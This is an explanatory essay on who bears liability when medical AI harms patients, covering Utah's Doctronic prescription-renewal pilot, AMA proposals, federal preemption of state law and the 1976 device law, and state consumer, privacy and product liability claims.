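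The pilot began with 190 common drugs and excluded injectables and medication for pain and ADHD, as Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After that, the software could work alone, with a random 10 percent of renewals checked for safety.

A review of 250 cases can detect common errors but not rare ones. Even if the doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. A doctor reviewing an order may also miss an ulcer the patient never mentioned.

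Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the only publication about its technology as of July was a paper by company scientists on 500 telehealth consultations, in which the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80 percent of cases. Neither figure measures how often a renewal harms a patient.

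Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, said he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to stop it because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. Smith, speaking for himself, pointed out that the program's drug list included blood thinners and that patients' conditions often change within six months. The five AI specialists who oversee the program, none of them a doctor, say they have put many safeguards in place. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said Doctronic had, if anything, been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial cases to doctors. Several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list after safety complaints, so Utah was in effect working out which renewals are low-risk while patients were already using the service.

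Bressman, not Shachar, criticizes Utah for letting the company start the pilot first and study its performance later. He thinks the state should have required data on renewals beforehand, and that the software, when used this way, is a medical device under FDA guidance. The FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot when he wrote in April.

In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. While doctors review renewals, the 2025 rule would make them and their institution liable. Once the software worked alone, liability would pass to Doctronic. This change may matter less than it would in a hospital, because Doctronic both develops the software and runs a medical service. If it also employs the reviewing doctors, it would be a defendant either way.

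Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and says this holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. The policy makes it more likely that a patient who wins a lawsuit will be paid. But liability insurance normally pays only when the insured party is legally responsible, and an insurance contract cannot determine which standard a court applies. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would address both problems by licensing AI services as healthcare providers and requiring cover equivalent to malpractice insurance.

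### Doctors, hospitals and AI companies

In *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, the American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician. Bressman and his co-authors want a separate license for AI with its own scope, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but they conflict more directly over liability.

Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association set out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organizations in the autumn of 2026. Its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can make the buyer cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. Bettelheim reported that the association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate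 liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance, in addition to the shield for physicians it called for in November.

This leads to much the same result as the 2025 rule for software that works alone, but to a nearly opposite result for supervised software. If a doctor uses the tool as intended and approves the doubled dose, the 2025 rule makes the doctor and the hospital liable. The association would instead make the developer liable, along with the hospital if it had required the tool.

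The disagreement depends on how many errors a supervising doctor can catch. The association gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify. Holding the doctor responsible for that error would do little to prevent it. But any competent doctor can see that 10 milligrams is twice the usual dose, and protecting the doctor from liability would weaken the reason to question it. A rule that based liability on whether the doctor could reasonably have detected the error would handle both cases better than either proposal, although it would give patients and insurers less certainty in advance. It would also fit Shachar's earlier argument that most clinicians cannot be expected to find bias in complex software.

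Hospitals are having a similar argument with AI companies. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reported that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson also said that Utah was considering shared liability, and saw Doctronic's insurance as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk.

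According to Anderson, hospitals are most concerned about agents in high-risk uses, where clinicians may not know why the software acted as it did. The 2025 rule would help hospitals least in these uses, because it leaves higher-risk functions with the clinician and the institution. A hospital could refuse to use agents for high-risk work, or negotiate a contract that requires the developer to reimburse it.

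The monitoring that a license depends on is also in dispute. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In November 2026 the FDA was still considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

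## Federal preemption and the states' role in medical AI liability

American states decide who may practice medicine, which is why Utah could let software renew prescriptions. States also make most injury law, through their legislatures and courts. A federal rule that displaces state law can therefore change who pays when medical AI harms a patient. If the rule blocks the claim against the developer but leaves malpractice law alone, the patient can sue only the doctor and the hospital.

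A December 2025 executive order targets state AI statutes. Congress could go further and also displace judge-made negligence and product liability rules. A 1976 law already blocks some claims over medical devices that the FDA has reviewed. Shachar has written about both the order and the device law, but her clearest statement on liability concerns devices.

### The executive order

The order, which President Trump signed on December 11, requires the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House will also try to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Trump Targets State AI Laws*, the order exempts state laws on child safety, AI data centers and a state's own use of AI. It has no exception for health care. By mid-October 2025, legislators in 47 states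 had introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care, and 33 of the bills had become law, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care*. One of these laws, in Illinois, bans apps from providing therapy.

Shachar responded to the order in a February 2026 JAMA article, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, written with the health policy scholar David Blumenthal and the law professors Glenn Cohen and Nicole Huberfeld. In a 2023 survey, they note, roughly two-thirds of physicians reported using AI, but federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care. States had begun to fill this gap in oversight, and they write that the order "purports to undo most state legislation" and discourage more. The article discusses the order's implications for medical AI, the legal questions it raises, and the merits of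 letting states experiment. Its abstract is about state regulation and does not mention patients' injury claims.

The main legal question is whether the president's order can preempt state law, since the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law and an order is not a statute. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Shachar called the order possibly unconstitutional. She said the power to preempt generally comes from Congress, which had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. On one of those occasions, in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026, *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*). Under the previous understanding of federalism, Shachar said, "a challenge here would be very likely to succeed."

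Shachar may well be right about the order, but the task force doesn't have to rely on it. In a suit against a state, the Justice Department can argue that the state's law conflicts with an existing federal statute, or that it burdens interstate commerce more than the Constitution allows. A court could accept either argument without giving the order any weight. A state may also choose to weaken its law rather than spend years defending it.

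The order may have helped weaken a Colorado law that banned "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence decisions about health care, housing and other services. According to *Governing AI for Mental Health*, the order set the stage for a court challenge, and the state responded by replacing the law with a scaled-back one. But Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law before the order, under heavy lobbying from the technology industry, so the order was at most one cause. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the original law, which Colorado had already repealed.

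The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In August the department filed in support of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is suing Minnesota over its ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That month the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) called it unclear whether the task force was reviewing any state law specific to AI in health.

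The order has little direct effect on malpractice law, because a judge who applies the ordinary standard of care to a doctor who followed a faulty algorithm is not enforcing an AI law. A state that passed a special liability statute for medical AI, like the Cicero Institute's model bill, would be more exposed to the order.

### What Congress could displace

Congress can override judge-made tort law as well as state statutes, and a few words in the federal statute often determine whether it has. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" for devices to cover the duties that courts impose through injury suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which concerned a boat engine without a propeller guard, the Court held that a ban on state "law or regulation" did not cover such suits. The boating statute also had a clause preserving common-law liability. A federal AI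 statute could use either kind of wording.

Several proposals were circulating in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would set a federal floor, overriding state laws only where they conflict with it and allowing stronger protections. Reed Smith contrasts this with the executive order, which seeks something closer to a ceiling. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the draft would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models." That phrase might include a statute requiring developers to test dosing software on people with weak kidneys, but probably not an ordinary negligence suit over a doubled dose, since negligence law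 applies to companies in general.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for developers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty would do little for a patient who received the wrong dose. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the override would extend to tort law.

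Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although the new Congress could still set a federal standard.

### When FDA review blocks a claim

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Under *Riegel*, a court asks whether the FDA has set requirements specific to the device, and then whether the patient's claim would add to or change them. A claim that the company broke the FDA's own requirements can survive because it adds nothing to them. The result depends heavily on how the device reached the market.

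| Route to market | What the company must show | Patient's claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective | Usually barred |
| De novo classification | Special controls make a new kind of device reasonably safe and effective | Courts disagree |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Usually allowed |
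| No FDA review | Nothing | Not barred by the device law |

Premarket approval gives a company the most protection. In November 2025, for example, a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the state-law claims against the maker of a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). Few AI developers have this protection, because most of their tools reached the market through 510(k) clearance, where most courts follow *Lohr*.

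The de novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorize IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. When no doctor reads the images, the developer is often the most obvious party to sue, so whether the device law protects developers matters a great deal.

In *Desch v. Merz* (2023), a federal court in New York declined to find preemption for a de novo device, in what Ringel and Kenneally (2023) called an untested area of law. A federal court in Louisiana did find preemption in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which concerned a glucose monitor. The FDA's special controls for such monitors require clinical data on accuracy and specify what the label must address. The court held that these requirements were specific to the device, so a claim that the design was unsafe or the label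 inadequate would add to them. Tauber (2024), who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend device makers, welcomed the decision as the first of its kind. The court had given the patient another chance to plead that the company failed to warn of a risk, but Tauber reported that it later found that claim preempted too.

Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024) addressed these claims in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, which appeared five days after the first *Dickson* ruling. They predicted, though not with certainty, that the Supreme Court would reject preemption for de novo devices because it increasingly follows the text of statutes closely. They also argued that patients should be able to sue, because a company that must pay for injuries has to count them among its costs, and because lawsuits provide a failsafe when regulators miss a defect, which is more likely with a new technology.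 They thought allowing lawsuits would preserve innovation without sacrificing patients' health.

The main argument for preemption, which the majority made in *Riegel*, is that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may punish a design that the FDA accepted after weighing its harms and benefits. This argument is more persuasive when the FDA has studied a stable product in detail than when it has reviewed software that may perform differently in another hospital or after an update.

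The prediction looks less secure than it did in 2024. In *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026), a pesticide case, the Supreme Court found *Riegel* instructive and described the preemption clauses in the pesticide and medical device laws as nearly identical. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* treats the decision as useful precedent for device makers. But the Court was not deciding whether special controls count as device-specific requirements.

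If courts generally adopt the reasoning in *Dickson*, preemption could extend beyond de novo devices to many devices with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA applies special controls to those as well. In *Kelsey v. Alcon* (2019), a Utah court held that these controls barred claims of defective design and manufacture. Most AI developers could then raise a preemption defense that only a handful have now. In the case of the doubled blood thinner, a patient hurt by cleared dosing software might lose the claim against its developer before any expert had examined the software, while the doctor and hospital would remain liable for malpractice. If the software were exempt from FDA review, the same patient could sue the developer.

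### Whom state law makes answerable

A patient's remedy depends on the kind of harm, even where federal law does not preempt state law. The Congressional Research Service describes three bodies of state law that people have used in lawsuits over health AI, each of which applies to a different defendant.

Every state has consumer protection statutes that prohibit deceptive business practices and often unfair ones. Members of health plans have used them against insurers that allegedly let an algorithm deny coverage without meaningful review by a doctor. Because of preemption, patients with similar complaints can have different rights depending on who provides their insurance. Two federal courts held that the Medicare statute displaced consumer protection claims against private Medicare plans, though it left other claims, such as breach of contract, intact. Another court let similar consumer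 protection claims proceed against a private insurer under the federal law on employee benefits.

State attorneys general can enforce these statutes too. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which a federal ban on state "AI laws" might not cover.

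An Illinois privacy law lets people sue a private company that mishandles face scans or other biometric identifiers, and a court has allowed a claim over Skin360, an app that assesses users' skin from a face scan. The law excludes scans captured from a patient in a health care setting, so it would seldom help someone whose hospital used a faulty tool. It also does not compensate for a missed diagnosis.

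Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product, and possibly to the makers of its parts. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case, the court allowed claims against both the chatbot's developer and Google, whose language model was allegedly part of the product. It dismissed the parts of the claim based on what the chatbot had said. The ruling on Google could help a patient injured by a medical AI assistant built by several companies, since a company that supplied only the base model might still be liable. The patient would have to show that integrating the model made the product defective. Most of these suits are at an early stage, and no court had decided their merits by August 2026.

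### One national rule or fifty

Thomason and colleagues make the most developed case for a national rule. Until 1976, the FDA did not review devices before sale, and California required its own approval. A federal committee linked devices to 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries over ten years. Lawsuits did not make up for the lack of review. More than 200,000 women filed claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, but its maker went bankrupt and most of those injured received only about $750 to $2,000.

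Thomason and colleagues see a similar patchwork forming for AI. They argue that a device should be as safe in one state as in another, and that small developers are the least able to comply with many sets of rules. They would limit preemption to AI in health care, combine it with better FDA oversight, and let states regulate how clinicians use the tools. Insurers want consistency too. An official of a trade group for nonprofit health plans told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients care. This claim is plausible, but it comes from an industry that the laws regulate and doesn't show how much the laws slow adoption.

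The history supports federal review more strongly than barring lawsuits. Much medical AI still gets no FDA review, so preemption without new oversight would leave patients with neither protection. The proposed split between products and practice would also affect who pays. If Congress copied the 1976 wording, courts would probably follow *Riegel* and block many claims against developers, while doctors and hospitals remained subject to state malpractice law. Thomason and colleagues themselves complain that vendors' contracts already push legal risk onto clinicians and hospitals.

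One argument for letting states set different rules is that nobody yet knows which rules work. States can try different ones, and a mistake in one state does less damage than a mistake in a national law. But these experiments are useful only if someone measures the results, and many of the rules are vague. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that most of the state insurance bills he had seen require a person to approve the AI's decision without defining how much review is enough. States also cannot regulate the self-insured health plans that many employers use.

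State action may also be the only protection available for now. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about 8 to 12 percent of health plans used AI to support denials of treatment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that the administration intends to replace state safeguards with federal ones. "The question is, should it be state or not at all?" he told KFF Health News.

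Uniformity matters more for a product's design than for compensation. A developer cannot easily build 50 versions of a dosing model, but companies in other industries routinely pay damages under different states' laws. Congress could set one minimum standard for testing and disclosure and expressly preserve state injury claims. Developers would still face some uncertainty, because a jury in one state might find a design defective after a jury in another had accepted it.
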